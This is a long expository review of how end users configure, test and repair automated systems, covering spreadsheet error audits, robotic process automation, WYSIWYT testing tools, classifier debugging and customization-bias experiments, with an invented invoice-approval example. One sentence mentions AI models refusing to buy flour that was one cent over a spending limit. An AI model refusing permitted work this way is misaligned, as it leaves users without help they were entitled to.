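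Audits of spreadsheets in actual use also find errors in most of them, but people often quote the results carelessly. *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), a press article about the review by Poon and colleagues, makes the figure sound new, but the review took it from earlier publications. The same percentage appears in Panko's summary of audits published between 1995 and 2001, which covered only 85 spreadsheets. *Correctness is not enough* points out that such samples may be biased in either direction. Auditors may see the spreadsheets that someone already suspects, or the most useful ones, which have had more scrutiny than usual.

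The measured error rate also depends heavily on the audit method. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports errors in only 24 per cent of 367 spreadsheets across seven field audits, but in at least 86 per cent of the spreadsheets in the most recent audits. The older audits mostly used methods unlikely to catch the majority of errors.

The number of critical errors is much less certain. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two experienced auditors independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". The accounting firm KPMG counted only errors that would matter to a decision-maker and found them in 91 per cent of the 22 spreadsheets it audited. The two auditors and KPMG must have defined a serious error very differently.

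One mistake can also spread widely. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average.

Many mistakes are omissions. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45 per cent of errors were in logic, 23 per cent were mechanical slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31 per cent were omissions. In another, 53 per cent were omissions. Participants had to estimate the cost of a wall that a crew of two would build in three eight-hour days, and nearly all the omissions came from forgetting the number of workers, days or hours. People are particularly bad at finding omissions afterwards, since there is no wrong cell to look at.

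Practice building spreadsheets seems to reduce errors less than one would expect. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites a comparison that found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it.

### Recorded clicks

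With robotic process automation, a person can configure a task by demonstrating it. The software records the sequence of clicks and keystrokes, and a specialist usually turns it into a script. This captures a procedure that the user might struggle to describe, but it doesn't capture the user's reasons. If a clerk clicks on the third invoice in a list because it is the oldest, the recording may contain only its position, and the bot will open the third invoice the next day even if another one is older.

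Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, explain that such bots can fail when a button moves or someone renames a field on a form. They interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large company that had automated one invoice process. The company needed more than 12 months to get from the contract to a working bot. The bot was 60 per cent accurate at first and reached 95 per cent after six months of corrections. At 95 per cent accuracy, a firm with 10,000 invoices a month would still have 500 errors a month.

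Five people working with the bot could do what had previously taken 20, even though two full-time employees had to monitor it because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The company still decided against automating other processes this way. This is one manager's account of one project, and it isn't really a case of configuration by end users, since the company needed outside consultants and three employees to set the bot up.

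### Instructions in plain language

An end user could instead tell an AI agent, "Pay small invoices from suppliers we know, and ask me about anything unusual." An instruction like this can cover situations that nobody thought to put in a table. But the agent has to work out what "small", "know" and "unusual" mean, and it may or may not treat a changed bank account as unusual. The user also can't list the combinations of conditions, because there is no fixed set of conditions. Even an exact limit has to be interpreted, as shown by the models that refused to buy flour because it was one cent over the limit.

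More detailed instructions help agents complete tasks. Wornow and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 30 website tasks that an earlier GPT-4 system had failed. It completed 17 per cent of them without a step-by-step guide and 40 per cent with one. Models have improved a lot since then and need less help finding the right button. But an agent still can't identify the suppliers a firm trusts unless that information is in the records or somebody writes it down.

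In the same study, GPT-4 wrote better guides when it had a recording of someone doing the task. When it worked from a short description, 60 per cent of its guides were good enough to follow, and its guides contained 3.6 wrong steps on average. With screenshots and a log of someone's clicks, 93 per cent were good enough and the average fell to 0.6 wrong steps. This suggests that a clerk could demonstrate a task, then read and correct the resulting guide, which is much easier than correcting a script.

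Other products turn a plain-language request into a fixed workflow built from ready-made blocks. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which compares six language models on this job, distinguishes whether a workflow is well formed from whether it does what the user asked. A well-formed workflow can still contain the wrong blocks or leave out part of the task, which could produce silent errors.

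It is largely unknown how often people without programming skills get these automations right, and no study comparable to the spreadsheet audits exists yet. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) criticizes research for concentrating on technical correctness and benchmark scores while giving little attention to how novices understand and adapt code from language models. The 2026 studies leave the same gap. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* tests models, not users. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines workflows that people published on n8n, a service for connecting language models with other software, but it covers how people design automations, not whether the automations work.

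### Similar preferences, different settings

Even users who know what they want may not find the settings that produce it. In *Heterogeneity in Customization of Recommender Systems By Users with Homogenous Preferences*, Solomon (2016) studied new users of two recommender systems and found that people with similar preferences configured the same system in very different ways. These differences persisted beyond their first few attempts.

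An experiment with a system of this kind offers a possible explanation. In his dissertation, *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, Solomon (2015) gave online participants a set of preferences and paid them for choosing an exercise that matched it. Some participants could configure software that suggested exercises, using three sliders that they could also rank by importance. The sliders did not correspond to the preferences. In the dissertation's example, a participant had to look for something fun, convenient and suitable for one person, but the relevant slider ran from solitary workouts to fun with friends, so two sensible people could easily have set it differently.

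The five suggestions that participants got from their own settings were worth 46 points on average, although at least one exercise was always worth the maximum of 80. Participants who used the software chose no better than those who picked from the full list without it.

Harper, Xu and Kaur (2015) report a more favourable result from letting users of a recommender adjust how popular and how recent its suggestions were. Users with these controls rated the suggestions much more highly. They also settled on different values, which Harper and colleagues take as a reason to give people control. Solomon's finding makes these different settings weaker evidence of different preferences. The high ratings don't prove that the results were better either, because people tend to agree more with a system they have configured themselves.

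Two accounts managers who would make the same decision about every invoice might still write different rules. If their settings differ, the firm would learn more about whether they disagree by asking both to decide the same ten invoices than by comparing the settings.

### Free configuration or a short menu

A firm can avoid many of these mistakes by letting users choose only from a short menu of safe options. In the invoice process, the menu might offer limits of $500, $1,000 or $5,000, while a fixed rule sends every changed bank account to a person. No user could then create the conflict in the decision table. Managers with the same preferences would also be more likely to choose the same settings.

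Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, tested this approach with software for training a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Users chose which columns of their data to use and what to predict, and the software set everything else to safe defaults. A chat assistant explained the options and results. All 24 participants built a working classifier for identifying fake news articles.

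Participants had more trouble understanding the result. In another task, the classifier performed poorly because some categories had far fewer examples than others, and 17 of the 24 participants recognised this. Eighteen felt at least somewhat certain that they had found the problem. Only eight had never trained a model before, and everyone used the same software, so the study can't show that novices would have done worse with more freedom. It does suggest that safe defaults can help people build a working system before they understand its weaknesses.

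The main argument for free configuration is that a menu contains only what its designer foresaw. If users know something the menu can't express, such as which customers got priority at the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, they have to apply that knowledge by hand or leave it out. Most of the services Palekar and colleagues tested prevented certain errors only because they lacked the features involved. A user who can't add a second condition to a rule can't combine two conditions wrongly, but also can't ask for an alert when something moves in the house while everyone is out. A bad default is also a configuration mistake, and it affects everyone who uses the menu.

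Restrictions can leave useful options in place, however. Two of the eight services allowed several conditions but blocked combinations that made no sense, such as two events that would have to happen at the same instant. One of them showed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule. The other offered only two patterns, "if any of these events happens" and "while all of these states are true". Users lose almost nothing with this kind of restriction, and it would have stopped half of Huang and Cakmak's participants from writing the 9:00 rule.

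It would not have supplied a missing condition, and leaving out a condition is probably the more dangerous mistake in a payment process. There is therefore a strong case for a fixed rule for actions that are expensive to reverse, such as paying into a new account. Users can have more freedom over which invoices get priority or who reviews them, because a mistake there costs less and somebody is likely to notice it. Both kinds of menu need an option to send an invoice to a person, so that cases the designer did not foresee become exceptions instead of errors that nobody notices.

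## Testing and repairing a configuration

A user who has written a rule needs to find out whether it works and to change it safely if it doesn't. Programmers would test the rule by running it on chosen inputs and judging the results. They would then debug it by finding and correcting the fault, the part of the configuration that produces the wrong result. End users can do much of this without reading code, because they can often recognise a wrong result even if they can't explain it. They mostly need help choosing what to test and tracing a wrong result to its cause.

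### Ticks, crosses and coloured cells

The best-studied tool for testing and repairing a configuration is "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT), which researchers at Oregon State University began developing for spreadsheets in the late 1990s. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) explains it with a small office-supplies spreadsheet that adds an order of pens and paper clips to the existing stock and checks the cost against a budget.

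At first, every cell with a formula has a red border, because nobody has tested it. The user looks at the answer in the budget cell, decides that it is right for the quantities entered, and ticks it. The software works out which other formulas contributed to that answer and turns their borders fully or partly blue. The budget cell's border turns only partly blue, because its formula has two branches and the user has tested only one. To test the other, the user has to enter a different order. If the user later edits a formula, the affected borders lose some of their blue, which shows what needs testing again.

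The colours depend on links between cells. A link connects the formula that produces a cell's value to a formula that uses that value. It counts as tested once it has contributed to a result that the user ticked. An indicator above the spreadsheet shows the percentage of links tested.

A score of 100 per cent does not prove that the spreadsheet is right. The commission formula from the previous section, for example, used "greater than $1,500" when the policy was "$1,500 or more". A user who tries sales of $1,000 and $2,000 sees the right commission both times, and every border turns blue. A salesperson who sells exactly $1,500 still gets too little. Anyone testing a limit should therefore try a value exactly on it.

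When a value is wrong, the user can mark it with a cross. The software then shades every formula that contributed to the value, and uses darker shades for the more suspicious ones. One version of the tool calculates suspicion from the crosses and ticks on results that depend on a formula:

suspicion = max(1, 2 × crosses − ticks)

A score of 1 or 2 means low suspicion, 3 or 4 medium, 5 to 9 high, and above 9 very high. A tick that lies between a formula and every cross blocks the crosses, so the formula gets the lightest shade.

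Suppose a spreadsheet calculates a discount, subtracts it to get a net price, works out the tax on the net price and adds that tax to the net price to get a total. The user notices that the total is wrong and marks it with a cross, which gives all four formulas a score of 2 and a darker shade. The user then ticks the correct net price. This stops the cross from counting against the net price and the discount, so only the tax and the total keep the darker shade. But if the user also ticks the tax when it is wrong, the shading points to the total, whose formula is correct.

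In *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003) watched ten business students look for five seeded errors in each of two spreadsheets. All ten had coloured borders and could tick values they judged correct, but only five could also mark wrong values with a cross. These five placed 241 ticks, 11 of them wrong, and no wrong crosses. They often ticked a value when they were unsure, but hesitated to contradict the computer with a cross. Four of the wrong ticks distorted the shading that was meant to help locate errors, and this set back three of the five students. One searched for more than six minutes, and another did nothing for almost seven.

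The crosses were still useful, mainly because they changed how students searched. When a wrong value appeared in one cell and the fault was in another, students found the fault only by following the links between cells. They found 16 faults this way and none by opening formulas at random, although they had tried that first in seven of the 16 cases. Once the shading appeared, students looked only at shaded cells and usually began with the darkest. One student got stuck with three faults left, then placed a cross and fixed all three within seven minutes.

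Overall, the students with crosses found the fault behind 63 per cent of the wrong values they noticed, compared with 57 per cent for the others. With five people in each group, that difference means little. Students treated crosses as a last resort. One placed a single cross, saw nothing change except the cell he already knew was wrong, and never used the feature again.

How the tool displays possible faults may matter as much as how it calculates them. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005) took the ticks and crosses of 20 people without programming experience and fed them into different versions of the tool. Both the information a version stored and how it turned that information into shading significantly affected how well it pointed to faults.

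### Tests that the software suggests

*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) summarises the Oregon group's experiments, nearly all of which used second- or third-year business students. In two controlled experiments, students with the tool tested more of their spreadsheets, repeated fewer tests and made more correct changes to an existing spreadsheet than students without it. They also had a more realistic idea of whether errors remained. This matters because most participants in the coding experiment who left a silent error in a program were confident that the program was right.

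Users eventually run out of ideas for what to test. A feature called "Help Me Test" searches for input values that would exercise an untested link, and the user then judges the result. *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of studies by a group at Oregon State University, describes a 2002 trial in which 12 people had to modify a spreadsheet. The six who had the feature did much better. They tried their own values first and used the feature when that became difficult.

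Fisher and colleagues measured how many links such a search can reach in ten spreadsheets. They compared random values with a method that starts from the current values and adjusts them step by step until an untested branch runs. Random values reached 26 to 97 per cent of the links that any input could reach, depending on the spreadsheet. The step-by-step method averaged at least 94 per cent on every spreadsheet. Random values did nearly as well on seven of the ten once the researchers gave the software a sensible range for each input. No users took part, and a script ticked every result, so the percentages measure how much a user could test, not how many errors a user would find.

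Finding the inputs is often easier than judging the output. Poon, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, give the example of a supermarket with 5,000 products that wants to know how many fast-moving products make no profit. Checking the answer by hand is impractical, so the paper recommends testing relations between results. A user who doesn't know the right number still knows that adding one fast-moving product sold at a loss should raise it by one. In the example, someone has mistakenly written the formula for slow-moving products, so the number would not change and the user would know something was wrong.

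For invoices too, changing the order of the lines should not change the total, and doubling every quantity should never turn an invoice that needs review into one that doesn't. A user can check such relations without special software. This is an advantage over "What You See Is What You Test", which the Oregon group built into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet that few firms would have had.

Tools for ordinary spreadsheets can help as well. In *Strategy Centric Approach* (2010), participants who used StratCel, a debugging tool for Excel, found twice as many faults and fixed four times as many as participants who had Excel alone. They also took less time and found two faults that the researchers had overlooked. The designers built StratCel around the strategies that Excel users already followed when looking for faults.

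### Stating what should always be true

An assertion is a statement that should always be true of a value, for example that nobody works more than eight hours on a weekday. In the Oregon tool, the user enters it as a range, 0 to 8, and the software works out what the range implies for other cells. Five weekdays of 0 to 8 hours should give a weekly total of 0 to 40. In one test spreadsheet, the formula for the total counted Tuesday twice, so the possible range became 0 to 48. If the user has entered 0 to 40 for the total, the software circles the two ranges in red because they conflict.

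The warning is useful because it appears even in a week when the total looks plausible. The assertion gives the software a second description of what the user wants, separate from the formula, which exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Ordinary spreadsheets could already reject values outside a range in 2004, but, as Cook and colleagues note, they checked only what people typed in and did not carry the ranges through formulas.

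In a controlled experiment in 2002, 59 end users looked for faults, and some of the users had assertions that the researchers had written in advance. Those users fixed significantly more faults than the others. But users in a firm would have to write their own assertions, which even professional programmers often don't do.

Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003), in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, therefore tried to get users interested. They gave 16 business students the same kind of task without mentioning assertions. The software suggested deliberately poor ranges, such as −1 to 0 hours for Monday, and explained them if the student pointed at them. Fifteen of the 16 students entered at least one assertion. They wrote 279 in total, and 95 per cent were identical to those the researchers had devised. Students took more than 13 minutes on average to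 enter one on the first task, but less than four on the second.

The students' assertions did not always lead to a repair. Students fixed the fault after 18 of the 39 warnings about a value and 30 of the 54 warnings about conflicting ranges. They had limited time, so these figures may understate what users could do at work. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people will write good assertions, but not that doing so leaves them with fewer faults.

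Most of this evidence comes from one research group testing its own tools on students, in spreadsheets far smaller than many that firms use. The students had a written description of what each spreadsheet should do and knew it might contain faults. An accounts manager has to work from memory and may never think of testing. The tools probably help people who are already looking for faults, but it is much less certain that people would use them unprompted.

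### Testing a classifier

A system that learns from examples has no formulas for the user to inspect. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) adapted the ticks and crosses to a text classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into four topics: cars, motorcycles, computers and religion.

The software suggests which messages to check first. When the user ticks or crosses a message, the software copies that verdict to similar messages with the same label. A bar shows how many messages have a verdict, whether given by the user or copied by the software. If the classifier later changes or new kinds of messages arrive, the bar drops as a signal to test again. The experiment covered only the first round of testing, so it did not examine whether users respond to that drop.

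None of the 48 participants was studying computer science. They each used four versions of the software for ten minutes per version. Each time, they had 200 messages, 30 of which the classifier had put in the wrong topic. Three versions used different methods to choose messages for the participant to check, and the fourth gave no advice on what to check.

| Messages suggested first | Errors found, out of 30 |
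| --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 6.5 |
| Those the classifier was least certain about | 12.2 |
| Those least like its training examples | 10.3 |
| Those with the fewest informative words | 10.0 |

Participants found almost twice as many errors with the best version, but they still missed more than half. The most effective method, which ranked messages by the classifier's certainty, was weak at revealing errors made with high certainty. One short message asked about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, a religious group, but the classifier labeled it as computer-related with high certainty. Only 9 of 24 participants found this error with that method, compared with 19 of 23 when the software ranked messages by informative words. A firm that sends people only the cases its software classifies with low certainty will have the same weakness, and could reduce it by also sending some that look unusual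 for other reasons.

The study is known for a tenfold gain in efficiency, which refers to how many messages had a verdict. Participants did not find ten times as many errors. They made an average of 55 judgements in ten minutes. When the researchers later applied these judgements to a set of 1,448 messages, the software extended them to cover 623, about eleven times as many.

The copied verdicts were also less reliable than that figure suggests. In the main experiment, 92 per cent of the ticks that the software copied to other messages were correct. But the classifier was already right about 85 per cent of all messages, so the error rate fell only from 15 per cent overall to 8 per cent among messages with copied ticks. Only 19 per cent of the copied crosses marked real errors. A user could reasonably check other messages before those with copied ticks, but in a payment process an error rate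 of 8 per cent would be far too high for the user to leave the ticked messages unchecked.

### Correcting the reasons instead of the results

After finding a classifier's errors, users usually repair it by giving it more examples with the right label. This is slow, and the classifier may generalize incorrectly from the examples. If a user moves an email from Bob about hockey into a sports folder, the software might start putting all of Bob's emails there.

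*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages into two folders and showed which words had contributed to each choice. Users could correct these reasons directly by adding words, removing them or dragging a bar up or down to change their importance, and they could undo any number of changes. Arrows showed which predictions had become more or less certain after each step.

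The method behind it, called naive Bayes, multiplies the evidence from each word and is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a firm sorts its suppliers' emails into invoices and complaints and has equally many of each. The word "refund" is four times as common in complaints, and "attached" is twice as common in invoices. An email that contains each word once is then 4 ÷ 2 = 2 times as likely to be a complaint as an invoice. If the email was actually an invoice, the user could drag up the bar for "attached" until the software treats the word as eight times as common in invoices. The email is then only 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 times as likely to be a complaint, so it moves to the invoices folder. The same change may also move complaints that mention an attached photograph into that folder.

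Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with ten example messages, five about hockey and five about baseball, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that only let them sort messages into the right folder.

People who received explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, 52 per cent higher than the 10.4 scored by the others. About three-quarters of this difference came from understanding that the classifier also used words with no obvious connection to the topic. Neither group understood well that folder size also mattered.

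Each correction they made also improved the classifier about twice as much. The researchers scored accuracy from 0 to 1, penalizing both messages wrongly put in a folder and messages wrongly left out of it. After 30 minutes, the average score was 0.85 with explanations and 0.77 without.

That comparison used classifiers that considered only a short list of words. When the researchers let the classifiers use every word in the sorted messages, the result reversed. The group without explanations reached 0.94 and the group with them reached 0.87. People without explanations had sorted 182 messages on average, compared with 47 for the other group, and the extra examples helped more once the classifier could learn from every word. Editing reasons therefore seems best when examples are scarce, such as when a firm has just introduced a new type of invoice. A firm that already has thousands of correctly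 sorted invoices should probably use those first.

These results may not apply well to language models, which have no short list of words and weights for a user to edit. A user can rewrite an agent's instructions but can't calculate how the new wording will affect other cases. The agent can explain its decisions, but its explanations may not match how it reached them. Kulesza and colleagues considered accurate explanations essential, partly because earlier research had found that people distrusted the least accurate ones.

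Correcting a language model can also change its behavior more broadly than the user intended. These broader changes were welcome when DiSorbo and colleagues trained models on human explanations, but a user who wants to change one rule may not want the others to change. The testing half of the method is easier to apply to language models, because a user can judge whether an agent made the right payment without knowing how it decided.

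### Repairing an invoice rule

The experiments ended once participants had changed the spreadsheet or classifier. In a working process, a repair affects every later case, so the user also needs to know what else it will change.

Suppose the firm from the earlier example orders chairs for $1,000. The supplier bills $1,030, which includes freight charges its contract allows. The software stops the invoice because it differs from the order by more than 2 per cent. A clerk approves it, and the same thing happens the next month.

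Before changing anything, the head of accounts should try to reproduce the problem by rerunning the invoice with the order, limits and supplier record as they were when it occurred. If the invoice now passes, the software may be producing different results for the same case, which a new rule would not fix.

The user then finds the cause by working backwards from the result. The invoice is $30 higher than the order because it includes a $30 freight charge. The contract allows this charge, but the matching rule has no condition for it. If a buyer had instead typed the wrong price into the order, the firm would need to correct the order and leave the rule unchanged.

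The quickest way to let the invoice for the chairs pass would be to raise the limit from 2 to 4 per cent. To see what else would change, the firm can replay last month's 10,000 invoices with the new limit, without paying anybody, and list those with a different outcome. The table gives invented results for this change and for a narrower one, which accepts a difference only if it equals a freight charge that the contract allows.

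| Change | Invoices no longer stopped | Approved unchanged by reviewers last month | Corrected by reviewers last month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the limit to 4 per cent | 180 | 150 | 30 |
| Accept freight under the contract | 122 | 121 | 1 |

With the higher limit, reviewers would check 180 fewer invoices a month, but they had caught overcharges in 30 of those. In the original example, reviewers fixed 200 of the month's 400 errors. They would fix only 170 with the higher limit, leaving 230 uncorrected. The 30 additional errors would also be silent, since nothing would stop those invoices for review.

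The narrower rule does much better, with one bad case in which the supplier had delivered an order in two parts and charged the full freight both times. The head of accounts can add a condition that allows freight only once per order, then run the replay again. The firm should also keep the chair invoice and the invoice with the double charge as permanent tests for future changes.

Replay treats the reviewers' past decisions as correct, although in this example they missed 50 of the 250 errors in the invoices they saw. Some of the 150 invoices they approved may have been wrong too, so somebody should recheck a sample. Past cases also can't show how suppliers will react. Once freight charges pass without questions, more suppliers may start adding them.

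Replaying cases through an AI agent takes more care. The agent must not be able to send emails or make payments during the replay. It may also decide the same invoice differently on different runs, so the firm should run each case several times. The firm should include invoices unrelated to freight, because a new sentence in the agent's instructions could affect those too.

After a successful replay, the firm can apply the rule to a few suppliers while clerks continue to review those suppliers' invoices. A small trial will catch a rule that often goes wrong but may miss one that rarely does. If the rule gets one invoice in 20 wrong, the chance that a trial with 30 invoices shows no errors is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent.

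Finally, the firm needs a way to undo a bad change and its effects. EluciDebug's undo button was enough for an experiment in which a wrong prediction had no consequences. In a payment process, restoring the old rule affects only future invoices. To recover money it has already paid out, the firm needs a record of which version of the rules was applied to each invoice.

### When one answer becomes a rule

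Some products skip most of this procedure. Kognitos' *Providing Human Input To Automation* describes software that emails a person when it can't determine how to proceed. The person answers a question, and the software uses the answer to finish the case and to handle similar uncertainty in later runs. The company presents this as an advantage over traditional automation, which someone would have to update, test and redeploy.

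A clerk with an invoice open knows why it is acceptable, and a system that learns from the clerk's daily decisions lets the firm capture that knowledge at almost no cost. At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, such a system might have recorded more of the staff's unwritten knowledge than any project to write better rules.

But the software may infer a broader rule from an answer about one case than the clerk intended. If the clerk answers "yes, pay it" for the chairs, they may mean only this invoice, but the software could conclude that it should accept this supplier's freight charges, all freight charges, or any difference of 3 per cent. The last interpretation is close to the higher limit in the table, which let through 30 overcharges, and without a replay nobody would find out until the money had been paid.

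Wrong answers would also do more damage. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 invoices that reviewers saw (5 per cent) were still wrong afterwards. If the software turned 100 such decisions into rules, about five rules would rest on a mistake. Normally, a clerk who misses an error gets another chance to catch it when the next similar invoice stops for review. Once the mistake has become a rule, similar invoices no longer stop, so clerks lose that chance.

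A firm can keep most of the benefit by separating the decision about one invoice from the decision to adopt a rule. The clerk's answer settles the invoice immediately, and the software proposes a rule in plain words, such as "accept freight charges from this supplier up to $50 per order". Until somebody approves the rule, the software still stops similar invoices for review, perhaps showing the earlier answer as advice.

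The person responsible for a policy should approve any configuration change that alters it. For a rule about payments, that would be the head of accounts, not the clerk who answered the email or the technician who runs the software. A second signature gives little protection by itself. At Citigroup, the official assigned to check the $81 trillion entry also missed the mistake. The approver should therefore see the replay results, especially the cases where the new rule produces a different outcome from people's earlier decisions.

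A clerk could reasonably introduce a rule alone if it sends more invoices to a person, because such a rule mainly takes up staff time, and staff will notice if their queue grows. A rule that lets more invoices through unreviewed can lose money without anyone noticing, so it needs approval from someone other than its author. It should preferably also have an expiry date, so that the firm has to reconsider it after the contract or the supplier has changed.

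## How configuring a system changes users' judgement of it

The person who writes a rule often also checks its results, and may judge them less critically after having configured the system. This tendency to agree more with a system's output after configuring it is called customization bias. It appeared in an experiment even though the participants' settings had no effect on the output. Firms might still expect the person who wrote the rule to be the best judge of its results, because that person knows how it works. The head of accounts who set the 2 per cent limit, for example, knows what the software compares and what it ignores.

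### What users gain from configuring

One argument for letting users configure a system is that they learn from it. They have to think about which facts should matter, and they can try different settings and compare the results. In Kulesza's experiment, people who edited a classifier's reasons understood it better than those who only sorted messages. But learning isn't guaranteed. Solomon describes a 1994 experiment by Kotteman and Davis with a financial forecasting spreadsheet. Users who could adjust its inputs were more confident in their decisions than users of a locked version, but their decisions were no better.

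The other argument is that people are more willing to use a system they can influence, even if they know it makes mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether a little control would be enough to make people willing to use an imperfect system. In a university laboratory, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was also available, and the researchers told participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

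Most participants had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model or on themselves. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its estimates, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, even though a change of two percentiles does little to correct an estimate that is off by 17.5. The model was chosen by 47 per cent of participants when its estimates were fixed, 71 per cent when they could change them by 10 percentiles and 68 per cent when they could change them by only two.

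Participants who could adjust the model's estimates earned more because more of them used the model, not because they corrected it well. A third experiment gives the clearest evidence of this because it randomly assigned its 818 online workers to a method for the first ten estimates. Those who had to accept the model's estimates made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. Those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles did no better than the unchanged model.

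These experiments did not measure whether people could tell which estimates were badly wrong. If they could, free adjustment should have improved the estimates, but it made them worse. However, participants had little chance to improve on the model because they saw only the facts it had already used. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something the model doesn't. A clerk who deals with the same suppliers every week often has such knowledge. Changing an estimate also overrides the model's output rather than configuring the model.

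The third experiment also found that giving people a little control over the model improved their opinion of it. For the second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust its estimates chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. This helps a firm whose staff ignore accurate software, but is less welcome if the firm relies on those staff to notice the software's errors.

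### Advice that ignored the settings

It is hard to test whether configuring a system makes people less critical of it, because different settings normally produce different results. People might agree more with a system they configured because their settings improved it. In the first experiment of his 2015 dissertation, Solomon avoided this problem by using a prediction aid whose settings secretly had no effect.

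Participants were paid online workers who had passed a baseball quiz. They predicted the scores of 12 past games from statistics about the two teams, whose names Solomon withheld. An exact prediction earned 20 points. Participants lost one point for each run they were off on either team's score, and ten more if they picked the wrong winner. Before each prediction, the aid recommended a score. Eight of its 12 recommendations matched the actual score. The other four had the wrong winner and would have earned five points each. Participants knew that the recommendations averaged 15 points and varied in quality, but not which ones were poor.

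One group of 49 people configured the aid before each game by choosing up to five of 27 statistics for it to emphasise, such as home runs or the starting pitcher's record. The other 119 people could see the settings but not change them. Each received the settings of someone in the first group who had rated the usefulness of the statistics similarly. Both groups therefore worked with settings they found sensible and received the same good and poor advice.

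People who had configured the aid picked its recommended winner more often, by an estimated 7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 12.9). They agreed more with both good and poor advice. They also felt much more in control, by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, although they had no control. They did not consider the aid more accurate. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly. By agreeing more often, those who had configured the aid gained some points on the good recommendations and lost some on the poor ones.

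Solomon also reports that people who configured the aid agreed with poor recommendations more often, by 9 per cent, but does not say what this is a percentage of. It is probably a percentage of each group's poor decisions. If so, it describes which mistakes people made, not how many, and does not mean that those who configured the aid accepted 9 per cent more of the poor advice. Solomon counts only one other kind of poor decision, rejecting good advice, which was more common in the other group, also by 9 per cent. The two differences would have to match if they were shares of all poor decisions. For example, if accepting bad advice accounted for 60 of every 100 poor decisions in one group and 51 in the other, rejecting good advice would account for 40 and 49, which is also a difference of nine.

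The 7-point estimate is clearer but far from precise, since the true effect could be anywhere from below one point to almost 13. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Solomon had to run the configuring group first to pass on its settings. But he found no meaningful differences between the groups beforehand.

### Why high expectations don't explain it

Before participants saw each recommendation, Solomon asked them how well they expected the aid to do. The two groups' expectations were about the same, so the difference in agreement can't be due to people thinking their own settings make the system better.

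His second experiment showed that expectations do matter in general. It involved 62 online workers, none of whom configured anything. He told half of them that the aid averaged 18 points and used complete data, and the other half that it averaged 12 and that its data contained errors. The displayed settings also looked sensible to the first half and poor to the second. Everyone received the same recommendations, which actually averaged 15 points. Those with higher expectations agreed more, whether the advice was good or poor. A supplier's claims about its software could have a similar effect on the staff who check it.

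Participants in the baseball experiment agreed more when the recommended team was the stronger one on the emphasised statistics. This was equally true of people who had not chosen the statistics, so the difference between the groups isn't explained by people choosing settings that favour the answer they already have in mind, then treating the result as confirmation. The same effect could still mislead anyone who reviews results by comparing them with the rules. If the software paid an invoice because it was within the 2 per cent limit, the reviewer may take the fact that it was within the limit as evidence that the payment was right.

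Solomon suggests two possible causes, neither of which the experiment tested: people may value what they have put effort into, or they may be too tired after choosing the settings to examine the advice closely.

### When the settings really change the advice

In the exercise experiment described earlier, 148 online participants looked for activities that matched assigned preferences. The software's suggestions depended on its settings. One group saw five suggestions based on their own settings, a second saw five based on settings that earlier users had chosen for the same preferences, a third saw both lists, and a fourth had no software. Each person made ten choices and learned their score after each one.

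The two kinds of list were about equally good on average, but people who had configured the software were more likely to choose one of its suggestions than people who saw only the other list. Their odds of doing so were about 1.7 times as high after adjusting for the quality of the suggestions and people's general trust in such software. Again, this did not lead to better choices.

Participants who saw both lists chose an exercise from their own in 67 per cent of rounds and from the other in 37 per cent, with some exercises appearing on both. They agreed with their own list about as much as people who saw only their own, although Solomon had hoped that a second list would make them more critical of the first.

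The exercise experiment is weaker evidence of bias than the baseball experiment. Participants had set the sliders to match their own understanding of the task, so their own list probably contained more of what they were looking for, even if the other list would have earned as many points. The baseball experiment rules out this explanation because the advice was identical. The exercise experiment mainly adds that people also agree more with a system when they actually control it.

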